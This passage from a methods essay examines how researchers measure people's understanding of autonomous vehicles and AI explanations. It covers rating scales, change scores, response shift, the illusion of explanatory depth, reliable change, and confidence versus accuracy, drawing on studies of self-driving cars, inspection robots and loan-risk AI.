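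The person who always answers 6 shows acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. On a list of four true statements, this person would score 0.67 and seem better informed than the operator who read the explanation. With three true statements and one false one, the score would be 0.33. On a balanced list, with equal numbers of true and false statements, the effect of the habit cancels out. The statements in the 2018 study were not balanced, since agreement with any of them counted as good understanding or a good explanation.

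Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, makes well-informed people look less informed than they are, even when half the statements are true and half are false. Someone who knows all four answers should give 7, 1, 1 and 7, for a score of 1. If that person tends to rate everything two points too high, the 7s can't rise any further but the 1s become 3s, and the score falls to 0.67.

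An average of 0 is also ambiguous. People can get it by answering 4 throughout, by answering 6 throughout, or by being certain and right about half the statements and certain and wrong about the other half (7, 7, 1, 1). The plain average of the ratings, with no signs reversed, identifies people who habitually agree, because theirs is 6 and the other two groups' is 4. Telling those two groups apart requires looking at the individual answers.

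### Why did the car stop?

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) had people rate false beliefs about a real vehicle. The researchers, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the self-driving car company Motional, wanted to explain the decisions of the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) published a journal version in *Nature* under the same title, with different studies of how people respond to the explanations.

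The planner is a neural network that compares possible paths and picks the one that most resembles human driving. The researchers replaced its last layer with a program called CW-Net, which first sorts each situation into named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist", and then picks a path. A screen in the car shows the probability of each concept. The researchers call these explanations causally faithful because CW-Net picks the path from the concepts alone.

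In a test of the car on a private track, a safety driver thought aloud before and after considering the explanations. In three situations the driver's first belief about the car was wrong.

- The car kept stopping shortly before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars and switched self-driving back on, it drove off.
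- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The screen showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers took the cone away, and the car stopped in the same place again.
- The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver supposed that the planner was handling cyclists properly. The probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. In fact the planner received no data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate backup system had braked each time.

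These tests are a good model for establishing right answers, though they refute the driver's beliefs more firmly than they confirm the explanations. Removing the cone proves that the car did not need a cone to stop, but not that the planner mistook something for a stopped vehicle. The evidence for that is what the screen showed and how CW-Net is built. For the parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used an alternative version of CW-Net that runs alongside the planner without influencing its choice of path, so its design did not guarantee that the explanation was faithful. The evidence for that explanation is that the car drove off once it had moved, but moving also changed its position relative to everything else.

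Statements about the car need careful wording. For example, "The car detected the cyclist" is true of the perception system but false of the planner, while "The planner chose to stop for the cyclist" is plainly false. The explanation also did not tell the driver what had stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says CW-Net revealed that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", but according to the *Nature* paper, the screen showed only a low probability, and the researchers found the configuration problem and the backup braking in a later analysis. The low reading was still useful because it made the driver more cautious, and he or she began engaging self-driving at lower speeds.

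### Rating the driver's mistake

For the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues recruited 120 members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and a control group saw placeholders. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's first, mistaken belief about each event. Mean agreement was 5.46 in the control group and 3.37 in the group that saw CW-Net's explanations, so the explanations made people less inclined to share the driver's mistake.

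The difference is 1.58 standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's *d*. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. The effects for the separate events were 0.83, 1.04 and 1.39. The overall effect can exceed all of them when researchers average each person's ratings, because averaging evens out some of the chance variation between people. A correlation of about 0.2 between one person's ratings of different events would produce the reported figure.

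On a scale from 1 to 7, the scoring rule above converts these means to −0.49 for the control group and 0.21 for the group with explanations. The control group fairly clearly held the mistaken belief. The explanations replaced that agreement with only mild doubt on average, since the second group's mean of 3.37 is a little below the midpoint.

Because the study compared two groups, nobody rated the same belief twice. Someone who rates "The cone made the car stop", reads that the car was "approaching a stopped vehicle", and then rates the statement again can easily guess that the researchers expect a different answer. The comparison also controls for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, even though every statement was false. If both groups are equally prone to agree, acquiescence raises both means by about the same amount and leaves the difference between them roughly unchanged.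 However, the researchers could not see how any individual's beliefs changed, and they had to assume that the two groups would have given similar ratings without the explanations.

Kenny and colleagues did not ask about the correct belief because they considered it "too leading". Hardly anyone watching a car stop beside a cone would guess unprompted that it was reacting to an imaginary vehicle. A statement mentioning one would suggest the answer to the control group, and people who had just seen "Approaching stopped vehicle" on a screen would only need to recognise the phrase to answer correctly.

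A lower rating for the wrong cause does not show that a person has found the right one. Someone who stops blaming the cone may now blame a pothole, or have no idea what the cause was. Two people with different mental models could both give the cone a 2. A list with several false causes and one true cause would distinguish these people, but it might give away the true cause. A researcher could reduce that risk by showing people the list only once, after the explanation, and comparing their answers with those of a control group that sees the same list.

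### The event that the researchers dropped

The 2024 version also describes a fourth event. Kenny and colleagues left it out of these results because CW-Net's explanation had not identified the real cause of the car's behaviour. That explanation still shifted people's ratings significantly, as the other three did.

One of the four results came from an explanation that missed the real cause. The researchers were right to leave it out of a study of whether good explanations correct mistaken beliefs, and they deserve credit for reporting it. It may be the most instructive of the four, because people moved away from their first belief just as they did after the explanations that the track tests supported. A shift in ratings shows that people accepted an explanation, but someone has to examine the vehicle to find out whether the explanation was true.

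The fourth event is a single case and was not designed to compare true explanations with false ones, but it is hard to see how the raters could have noticed the error. They could not remove a cone or look inside the planner, and the explanation came from the car's own software, which one would expect to be a reliable source. An operator on shore is in much the same position when MIRIAM gives a reason for the spiral.

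In the MIT News article, Kenny said that explanations in high-stakes settings must not be "potentially misleading", and that CW-Net's causal faithfulness gives "certain guarantees". These guarantees cover only the planner. The backup system, which is outside the planner, braked for the cyclist, so even a perfectly faithful account of the planner's reasoning would not have explained why the car stopped.

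The raters in this study were members of the public, not professional safety drivers. An experienced safety driver might have doubted a bad explanation, or might have trusted the screen more than a member of the public would.

### Choosing between two causes

The main text of the *Nature* paper includes neither the rating study nor the fourth event. Kenny and colleagues instead report a study of nine drivers, engineers and test specialists from Motional and 30 members of the public. Participants watched replays of the three events from the track, chose between two possible reasons for what the car had done, and rated their confidence. They also predicted what the car would do if something were different, and explained their prediction in their own words. Then they watched the replay again with CW-Net's explanation and answered the same questions again.

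The scoring resembles the rule for the 1 to 7 scale. Confidence in a correct choice counts as positive and confidence in a wrong choice as negative, so people improve by switching to the right cause, becoming surer of it, or becoming less sure of the wrong one. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public improved. Before the explanation, the public's written answers resembled the safety driver's original mistakes, which supports collecting false statements from people who have watched the vehicle. Afterward, their answers were closer to the real causes, according to a comparison by the language model GPT-5.

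Unlike the earlier study, this one included experts, and they and the public changed their answers in similar ways. It was also less cautious in some ways. Participants now saw the correct cause among the options before any explanation, and afterwards they could succeed by choosing the option that matched the words on the screen. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how many participants would have changed their answers on a second viewing without an explanation.

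The prediction questions partly address this, because the screen did not show the correct prediction. Among both the experts and the public, people whose choice of cause improved also tended to make better predictions. The link is partly a matter of logic, though, because people who think the cone stopped the car will expect it to drive on without the cone until they give up that belief.

Kenny and colleagues then ran a larger test with about 100 members of the public, using videos from public roads in Las Vegas. After each video, they blanked the screen and asked six two-choice questions. Four were about what information the car was using, one about why it was behaving that way, and one about what it would do in a different situation. One group saw explanations from CW-Net and the other saw the car's speed and steering. In surprising situations, such as an unnecessary stop, the explanations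 improved answers by 1.29 standard deviations on the information questions, 1.00 on the question about reasons and 0.61 on the prediction question.

These results are limited because the planner did not cause anything the car did in the videos. For safety, a human drove the autonomous vehicle (AV) in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers picked moments when the human happened to drive as the planner might have. A "correct" answer to "Why is the AV doing that?" can therefore only describe how the planner would have reasoned, and the researchers could not check it by taking away a cone.

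In unsurprising situations, people who were given explanations were worse at saying why the car was behaving as it was, by 0.51 standard deviations. Kenny and colleagues treat this as no effect because it was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With 51 people in one group and 48 in the other, a difference of that size has a p-value of about .01 before the correction. That is too weak to establish harm, but it doesn't justify saying that the explanations "did not affect" people's awareness of these situations.

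### A knowledge test for drivers

Government researchers use true and false statements too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has a form for three studies of driving automation in simulators at the University of Iowa. NHTSA's *Pre-Drive Questionnaire* contains 34 statements about a driving automation system. For each one, participants choose "True" or "False" and then state their confidence as none, slight, moderate or high. They include:

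- "The system can handle gentle corners"
- "The system will work on roads without lines or markings"
- "You may read a book while the system is active/engaged"
- "The system works even when the radar sensor is dirty"

According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024), the official notice of the studies, the form measures participants' "understanding (i.e., mental model)" of the system, and a second form measures it again after the drives. The participants are licensed drivers from the general public.

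The form has no "don't know" option, so someone with no idea has to skip the question or guess and mark "No Confidence". If a researcher counts the four levels of confidence as 0, 1, 2 and 3, makes them negative for wrong answers and divides by 3, the possible scores are the same as those of the 1 to 7 scale. A guess made without confidence scores 0, as a 4 does, and either could come from a person who has never thought about radar sensors or from one who has and can't decide.

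Two of the statements nearly contradict each other. One is that the driver needs to monitor the surroundings while the system is active, and the other is that the system "requires no monitoring by the driver". A person who marks both as true is probably agreeing out of habit or not reading. Other statements are easy to get right without knowing anything about the system. "Inclement weather may impede the system's ability to identify objects and road markings" is likely to be true of almost any car with a camera, because it is only about what may happen.

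Many right answers depend on which system the participant drives. NHTSA's supporting document *Human Interaction with Driving Automation Systems* describes one study with systems of high, medium and low ability and another with systems that take more or less risk. A capable system might handle a shifted lane in a work zone where a weaker one does not, so the researchers need a separate set of right answers for each system.

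Participants complete the first form before a training presentation and the second after both the presentation and the drives. NHTSA intends the comparison to show how exposure to the system affects understanding, but a higher score on the second form could come from the presentation.

A questionnaire can also favour one kind of guess. Manser, Campbell and colleagues, in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator with two automated systems. They used multiple-choice questions, such as how the vehicle would respond in a given situation, and measured trust separately with statements on a seven-point scale. Drivers had more accurate mental models of the more capable system. In deliberately difficult situations, such as worn lane markings, that system kept driving smoothly while the other became unsteady or followed too closely. A driver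 who assumed that the car would cope would therefore tend to be right about the capable system and wrong about the other, without understanding either. The questionnaire for each system therefore needs some situations that the system handles well and some that it does not.

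## What a change between two ratings means

When operators rate their own understanding, the researcher has no right answer to compare the ratings with, so relies on the change score, the second rating minus the first. Suppose an operator rates "I understand how this vehicle decides what to do next" at 4, reads an explanation, and then rates the same statement at 6. The explanation may have improved the operator's understanding, but operators also change their ratings because they start to judge themselves by a different standard, the first rating makes them pay attention, they want to please the researcher, or they have had some practice. Ratings also vary by chance, and those near the top of the scale have little room to rise.

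### A different standard

A rating of one's own understanding depends on what a person knows and on how much they think there is to know. An explanation can change both. In this invented example, an operator who has supervised a vehicle for a year rates the statement at 6. The explanation then mentions currents, battery charge, the order of tasks and legs on which the software forbids GPS fixes. The operator now knows more, but has also learned that there was more to know than they had thought, and answers 5. The researcher then asks the operator to rate, in hindsight, how well they understood the vehicle before reading the explanation, and the operator answers 3.

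| Baseline | Rating after the explanation | Change score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating: 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Earlier understanding, judged in hindsight: 3 | 5 | +2 |

The explanation seems to have worsened the operator's understanding when measured against one baseline and improved it considerably when measured against the other. The 3-point gap between the baselines is an estimate of the response shift, the change in the standard the operator uses to judge their own understanding.

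Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that a change in the standard people use to rate themselves can invalidate even a properly randomised experiment. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but only the people who receive the real explanation have a reason to change their standard. If a control group rates itself 6 both times, while the operators who read the explanation go from 6 to 5, the explanation would seem to have lowered their understanding by a point. Howard recommended asking for the earlier rating in hindsight, which evaluators call a retrospective pretest or "then-test". Nakonezny and Rodgers describe the usual order: people first rate themselves as they are now, then report what their score would have been before the training. This is meant to make them apply the same standard to both ratings.

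The original evidence came from evaluations of training. *Retrospective Pretest*, an article on evaluating professional development, summarizes a 1979 finding by Howard, Ralph and colleagues that hindsight ratings described people's earlier state more accurately when, at the start, they "did not know what they did not know". In *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest*, Nakonezny and Rodgers found moderate evidence of a response shift among people who had received the training they studied. Changes measured from the hindsight baseline agreed better with an objective measure of change than changes measured from the first rating did. They also found that explicit wording on the points of the scale reduced the shift, so a researcher studying operators can take the simple precaution of defining in advance what a 4 and a 7 mean.

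Something similar happens with explanations of AI systems. In *Better Together* (2024), a study of novices, most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, yet said in conversation that it had improved. They told the researchers that they had changed what they counted as good understanding. The explanations had shown them gaps in their knowledge, and they filled some of these but realised that they could not look at everything on offer, so they rated their understanding as partial. A change score of 0 therefore did not reflect the improvement they described, although what they said aloud is also a self-report and may partly reflect politeness. The researchers suggest also asking people how much of the available information they think they have seen.

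The usual objection to hindsight ratings is that people have no record of how well they understood something half an hour ago. They have to reconstruct it, and someone who has just worked through an explanation is likely to believe it taught them something. The operator who answers 3 gets a change score of +2 whether they are correcting an earlier overestimate or assuming that a careful explanation must have helped and that they therefore started lower.

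Kelly adds that low hindsight baselines are tempting to anyone who wants evidence that a programme works, and that a more flattering result is not necessarily more accurate. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) describe how evaluators have used hindsight ratings to detect biases in first ratings, including those that come from limited experience and from the wish to present oneself well. But people can also present themselves well in hindsight ratings, by exaggerating how much they have improved.

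The hindsight question may also change the operator's rating of their present state. *The inclusion of then-test questions in post-test questionnaires* (2012), a study in patient education, found that people answered questions about their present state differently when the questionnaire also asked about the past. In the example, the operator might have answered 6 instead of 5 without the hindsight question. The researcher can avoid most of this effect by collecting the present rating before the operator sees the hindsight question.

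It would also help to ask the hindsight question of a control group that has read an empty explanation, one that sounds like an explanation but contains no information about the vehicle. If those people also lower their baselines from 6 to 3, the content of the real explanation can't be the reason. The empty explanation has to be convincing, though, because people who notice that it is empty won't believe they learned anything. A test with right answers, given before and after the explanation, would be a more direct way to decide between −1 and +2.

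### What the first rating does

Giving the first rating may have contributed to the operator's change from 4 to 6. The operator can tell from the statement that the researcher is interested in how the vehicle decides what to do, and so reads the explanation with that question in mind. The gain in understanding may be real, but an operator at work who has not been asked to rate anything would not gain as much from the same explanation.

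Practice also affects the second rating. By then the operator has spent more time with the map, learned what its symbols mean, and become used to the scale. The operator has also learned some things about the vehicle by watching it rather than from the explanation.

The wish to please is harder to deal with, since people who rate the same statement twice can guess what the researcher hopes for. A general habit of agreeing with statements would raise both ratings and largely cancel out in the subtraction, but an operator who wants to be kind to the people who wrote the explanation has no reason to raise the rating until after reading it.

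A control group that reads an empty explanation lets the researcher account for practice and, less completely, for the operators' wish to please. This group watches the same mission for the same time and rates the same statement twice, but between the ratings it reads something like "The vehicle is carrying out the behaviour planned for this part of the mission." If its ratings rise by one point and the other group's rise by two, the researcher can attribute about one point to the real explanation. This works only if both groups are equally eager to please, so the empty explanation must not be obviously empty.

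Both of those groups gave a first rating, so comparing them cannot show whether giving that rating made people more receptive to the explanation. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed adding two groups that skip the first rating. The averages below are invented.

| Group | First rating | Explanation | Last rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | Real | 6.0 |
| B | 5.0 | Empty | 5.4 |
| C | None | Real | 5.3 |
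| D | None | Empty | 5.0 |

A researcher with only group A would report a gain of 1.0. Among people who gave no first rating, however, the real explanation raises the rating by only 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3. Rating the statement twice raises it by 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4 even when the explanation is empty. The remaining 0.3 appears only when people both give a first rating and read a real explanation, as one would expect if the first rating made them read more attentively.

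Solomon's design needs many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, it would need about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that last effect of 0.3. The 2018 experiment at Heriot-Watt had only 21 participants. Researchers could run the full design with members of the public to find out roughly how much the first rating matters, but operators may react to it differently.

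It takes less work to omit the first rating and compare two groups afterwards, as Kenny and colleagues did with mistaken beliefs about a self-driving car, but then no individual has a change score. Howard's warning applies to all of these designs, including Solomon's, because people who receive a real explanation may judge themselves by a new standard whether or not they gave a first rating.

### Where the operator starts

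Some changes happen simply because the first rating was high or low, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose operators rate themselves at 5 on average and two ratings with nothing in between correlate at 0.7. An operator who starts at 3 is 2 points below the average, so the best guess for the next rating is 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.6. An operator who starts at 7 will drop to 6.4 on average. A very low rating is partly due to bad luck, such as a careless answer or a confusing moment in the mission, which is unlikely to happen again.

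Regression to the mean does not move the average of a whole group, but it becomes a problem when researchers recruit only operators who say they are confused, or when they split participants by first rating and report that the explanation "helped beginners most". In this example, beginners would gain 0.6 points without any explanation. A control group selected in the same way will drift by the same amount, so the difference between the groups is still informative. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the same issue about the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that most non-experts overestimate their abilities. Some of that effect is regression to the mean, but how much is still debated.

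Control groups do not solve the problem of a ceiling on the ratings. Participants in the 2018 experiment gave a first average rating of 6.2 out of 7, so their average could rise by only 0.8 of a point. An operator who has already answered 7 can only repeat it or go lower, so any wavering lowers the average. Two explanations of very different quality could both leave such a group at about 6.5. The researcher has to leave room for ratings to rise, for example by telling operators that a 7 means "I could predict what the vehicle would do in any situation that its software covers". Hindsight baselines also leave room, but they have the drawbacks already described.

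### The illusion of explanatory depth

In a well-known case from psychology, ratings of understanding fall, and the fall is a good sign. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, their name for people's tendency to believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

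When people rated themselves again along the way, their ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it did not just reflect general overconfidence.

According to Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to re-rate their *initial* knowledge. The later ratings were therefore hindsight ratings, like the operator's 3 in the example above. They were lower because people who tried to explain how a zipper works found out that they had never known, and many were surprised. If Rozenblit and Keil are right, the lower rating is the more accurate one, and a researcher who subtracts the first rating from a later one may record a loss just when people start to judge themselves properly.

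Experts can also overestimate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics. The software engineers and operators who rated themselves above 6 in 2018 may have understood the vehicles as well as they thought, but nobody asked them to write down how a vehicle chooses its next action and then rate themselves again.

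Part of the fall may instead occur because people answer a different question the first time, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) suspected in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. Asked how well they understand a zipper, people may think of what it does, and think about how the teeth lock together only when they have to explain it. In the terms used here, they would first be rating their functional understanding and later their structural understanding.

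To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told some of their 83 students to rate how well they generally understood each object, and others to rate their understanding of its physical workings. The second instruction reduced the fall by 0.6 standard deviations. It removed the fall for a manual air pump but only reduced it for a zipper. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* illustrates the ambiguity with someone who is trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

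This matters for the wording of statements about vehicles. An operator may take "I understand how the vehicle works" to be about the controls before the explanation and about the software afterwards. "I could explain, step by step, why the software chose this action" is clumsier but more likely to mean the same thing both times.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) told people at both ratings to consider whether they could explain how each step causes the next, but the ratings still fell. A control group typed out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table gives the results of the second experiment, in which everybody rated the same six devices on a scale from 1 to 7.

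| What people did between the ratings | Before | After | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explained a device, then re-rated that device | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Explained a device, then re-rated the other five | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Copied the description of a bedroom | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |

About half the fall would have happened without any attempt to explain. Meyers and colleagues mention several possible reasons. People tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a question about themselves. They may also think harder the second time, or take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was exaggerated. If a study of operators has no control group, this kind of drift could hide a small real gain, while the wish to please would produce a false one, so the researcher can't assume that the errors are all in the same direction.

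The ratings of devices that people had not explained are also awkward for the standard account. Trying to explain a zipper cannot reveal gaps in one's knowledge of helicopters, yet people became more modest about those too. So a fall does not have to mean that someone has discovered a particular gap. It may reflect a general loss of confidence, which could make an operator's rating more accurate or less, depending on how well they understood the vehicle to begin with. (More people dropped out of the groups that had to write an explanation, as Meyers and colleagues acknowledge, so those who stayed may not have been typical.)

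### Five ratings of one AI system

People in these experiments produced explanations, while operators mostly receive them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) had participants do both. They showed people without a technical background a table of 16 loan requests, with an AI system's estimate of each borrower's risk of defaulting. Coloured cells explained the estimates. Red marked facts about the borrower that had raised the estimate, blue marked facts that had lowered it, and a stronger colour meant a larger effect.

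Participants rated their understanding of the system on a seven-point scale at several stages. Of these participants, 107 did the study online by themselves, and another 40 did a slightly shorter version with a moderator present.

| When they rated their understanding | Online | With a moderator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After studying the estimates without explanations | 4.33 | (no rating) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
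| After writing down how the system works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

If the online study had stopped after people explored the explanations, the result would have been a gain of 0.42 in their ratings. Measuring the same people at the end gave a loss of 0.69 instead. The test results suggest that the lower ratings were more accurate, since these participants got an average of 2.66 of the eight questions right, and guessing would have given 1.86.

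Seeing their test results may have led some people to rate their score rather than their understanding. The moderated participants are more informative because their ratings fell by 0.65 as soon as they had to write down how the system works, before any test. The same task hardly changed the online participants' ratings. Moderated participants spent longer on the task (10.9 minutes on average, against 6.7) and had also spent much longer exploring the explanations. Chromik and colleagues had expected people to think harder with someone watching.

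The way the study explained its rating scale is worth copying. The researchers told all participants what levels 1, 4 and 7 meant, with 7 reserved for people who understood the effect of individual values and how they interact. This gave participants a common standard and left room for their ratings to rise. However, the online participants saw the estimates first without explanations and then with them, so their gain of 0.42 includes whatever they learned from spending more time with the table.

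Studies of explanations by language models have the same problem. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people rated their own comprehension of topics such as sleep before and after discussing them with a model. Ratings were between 2.1 and 3.1 before the conversation, depending on the topic and setting, and between 3.5 and 4.0 afterward. The researchers compared a basic version of the model with one meant to involve people more in building the explanation, and ratings rose with both. Since both versions gave explanations, comparing them can't show how much of the rise came from learning and how much would have followed any friendly conversation about the topic.

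### How far a rating has to move

Even without any of these influences, people sometimes answer the same question differently the second time. Psychologists describe this with a reliability, r, the share of the variation between people's ratings that reflects lasting differences between them. The rest is noise, which accounts for 30% of the variation if r is 0.7.

Change scores contain the noise of two ratings, while much of what is stable about a person disappears in the subtraction. If the ratings before and after the explanation vary equally and are equally reliable, and if c is the correlation between them, then

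reliability of the change score = (r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the reliability of the change score is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. So 60% of the variation in change scores would be noise, even though each rating is reasonably reliable by itself. A researcher who ranks operators by improvement, or looks for a link between improvement and age or experience, would be relying on scores that mostly reflect noise.

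The formula concerns differences *between* people, so a low value does not mean that the average change is wrong. If every operator's understanding rises by exactly one point, c equals r and the reliability of the change score is 0, because the operators do not differ in how much they improved, but the average gain of one point is still real. With 21 people, a standard deviation of 1 and the values above, an average change of a little under half a point would be distinguishable from chance.

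For a single operator the requirement is much stricter. With a standard deviation of 1, the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7) = 0.55. The noise in the difference between two ratings is larger by a factor of √2, which gives 0.77. By the usual 5% standard, a change has to exceed 1.96 times this figure:

1.96 × √2 × √(1 − 0.7) = 1.52 points

Clinical psychologists use this calculation, the reliable change index, to judge whether an individual patient has improved. An operator who starts at 6.2 can rise by only 0.8, which is too little to show that this person learned anything. Answers to a single statement are whole numbers, so in practice an operator has to rise by two full points, which is impossible for anyone who starts at 6 or 7.

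The value of 0.7 for r is an assumption, not a measurement from the vehicle study. If r were 0.5, the operator's rating would have to move by 1.96 points. If r were 0.9, it would have to move by 0.88, which is still more than someone at 6.2 can go up. Researchers can estimate r from a control group that receives an empty explanation, since differences in how far those people's ratings move are mostly noise. But ratings taken a few minutes apart will make r look too high, because people remember what they answered.

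The figures from Meyers and colleagues allow a rough check of the assumption of 1.5 points for a single statement. In the second experiment, some people copied out a description of a bedroom. The reported test statistic suggests that changes in their average rating of six devices had a standard deviation of about 0.44, so an individual's average would have to move by about 0.87 points to exceed that noise. For the one device that people had tried to explain, the corresponding figure is about 2.2 points. Some of that larger spread reflects real differences in how the attempt to explain affected people, but the assumption of 1.5 points does not look too pessimistic.

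The averages over six devices also illustrate the benefit of using more than one statement. The 2018 experiment had one statement for how the vehicles work and one for what they were doing. With four statements for each, and independent noise in each answer, the noise in the average would halve. An operator's average rating would then have to change by 0.76 points instead of 1.52, and the reliability of the change score would rise from 0.4 to 0.73. The average can also take values between whole numbers, so small changes become visible. An operator who starts with three 6s and a 7 could still rise by only 0.75 points, just short of the 0.76 needed, even by answering 7 to everything afterwards.

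Using four statements helps this much only if they concern the same kind of understanding without being nearly identical. An operator who notices that two statements are almost the same will give both the same answer, whether or not that answer is careless. Averaging also doesn't reduce the error from an operator who wants to please the researcher, because that operator will raise all four ratings together.

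## Rated understanding compared with tested understanding

A researcher can ask an operator a question with a known right answer, such as why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, and then ask how sure they are of their answer. The answer tests the operator's understanding, and the operator's confidence is a rating of that same understanding. A general rating is harder to compare with a test score, because an operator may correctly agree with "I understand how this vehicle works" and still misunderstand why it has just turned.

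Suppose three operators watch the spiral. Ana is 90% sure that the vehicle is coming up for a GPS fix, which is correct. Ben also chooses the GPS fix but is only 30% sure. Carla is 90% sure that the battery is failing. Ana and Ben would get the same score on a test, although Ben may well abort the mission as a precaution. If the operators only rated their confidence, Ana and Carla would look the same, although Carla is about to abandon the survey. Researchers need both answers to identify Carla, who most needs an explanation and has little reason to ask for one.

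Trying to explain how something works tends to lower people's ratings of their own understanding (the illusion of explanatory depth). A researcher who also wants a general rating should therefore collect it before participants try to explain anything or see any test results.

### Five explanations for a robot that stopped

Robb and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence in their 2023 study of inspection robots. They recruited participants through Prolific and analysed 238 sets of responses. Participants watched videos of a simulated robot on seven missions around a gas station. Two missions succeeded and served as practice. In the other five, shown in random order, the robot failed to finish, for instance because its battery was low. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence in that choice from 0 to 100. They then read the robot's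 explanation, chose again and rated their confidence again.

The researchers calculated one change score for accuracy, counting a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and another for confidence.

Suppose a participant correctly blames the battery for a failed mission, with a confidence of 60, then reads the explanation and blames an obstacle instead, with a confidence of 80. The accuracy change is 0 − 1 = −1, and the confidence change is 80 − 60 = +20. Robb and colleagues averaged each score over the five failed missions. If this person's answers about the other four stay the same, the averages are −0.2 and +4.

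A single signed score, like the one Kenny and colleagues used for self-driving cars, would give the same trial −80 − 60 = −140. Someone who went from right to wrong with a steady confidence of 70 would get the same score. With separate scores, the researcher can see that both people were misled and that only one became surer. Even then, a participant who switches to the right cause on one mission and to a wrong cause on another has an average accuracy change of 0, and their average confidence change does not show which of the two answers they became surer of.

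Each participant read explanations in one of five styles, assigned at random. The table lists paraphrased explanations for the low battery and compares each style with the control, which only restated the robot's goal.

| Style | The robot's explanation | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal only (control) | My goal was to get from point A to point B. | | |
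| Action | I could not follow my planned path. | Slightly worse, not significant | No significant difference |
| Action and circumstances | I could not reach my destination because I had been working hard and was low on power. | Better | Better |
| Action and history | I set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue. | Slightly worse, not significant | Better |
| Action, history and circumstances | I set off, then slowed to a stop because I had been working hard and was low on power, so I could not continue. | Better | Better |

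The control is an empty explanation, which studies of change scores need. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed among people who read it, so answering the same questions twice seems to have had little effect here.

Explanations that gave the circumstances made people more accurate and more confident. When the robot listed its past actions without the circumstances, people became significantly more confident but no more accurate. Robb and colleagues treat this as evidence that such a history might give people misplaced confidence. Accuracy fell slightly, which could be chance, but their argument depends only on confidence rising without a gain in accuracy.

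The statistical evidence is much stronger than in the 2018 experiment with underwater vehicles. Each participant contributed one averaged score to each Kruskal-Wallis test, so no one was counted more than once. With five groups, a value above 9.49 is significant at the 5% level. Robb and colleagues report 70.53 for the change in accuracy and 75.38 for the change in confidence (both p < .001). Differences between the groups account for about 30% of the variation in ranks for accuracy and 32% for confidence. For trust, which participants rated at the end, the value was 16.91 (p = .002), and group differences account for about 7% of the variation. Trust was highest when the explanation gave both history and circumstances, and significantly higher than with the control or the action alone.

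Whether the extra confidence was misplaced also depends on how confident people were at the start. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, use a "bias index", a person's mean confidence minus the percentage of answers they get right. Suppose a group gets 60% of the causes right and has a mean confidence of 45, so its bias index is −15. If its confidence rises to 58 while its accuracy stays the same, the index becomes −2, and the group judges itself more realistically. If its confidence had started at 70, the same 13-point rise would have taken the index from +10 to +23, making the group more overconfident. Robb and colleagues report the changes but not the starting levels, so either could have happened.

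Hong and colleagues recount a classic study in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians more and more information about one patient. The clinicians' confidence in their judgements rose considerably at each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. A history of the robot's actions may similarly raise people's confidence more than their understanding. It mostly repeats what they have just seen in the video, and they may take the match as confirmation of whatever cause they had in mind.

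The gains in accuracy need a different caution, because an explanation that mentions low power more or less gives away the right choice, as in the self-driving study where people chose between two causes. The researchers also created the faults and wrote the explanations to fit, so every explanation was true and the study could not show whether people would spot a wrong one.

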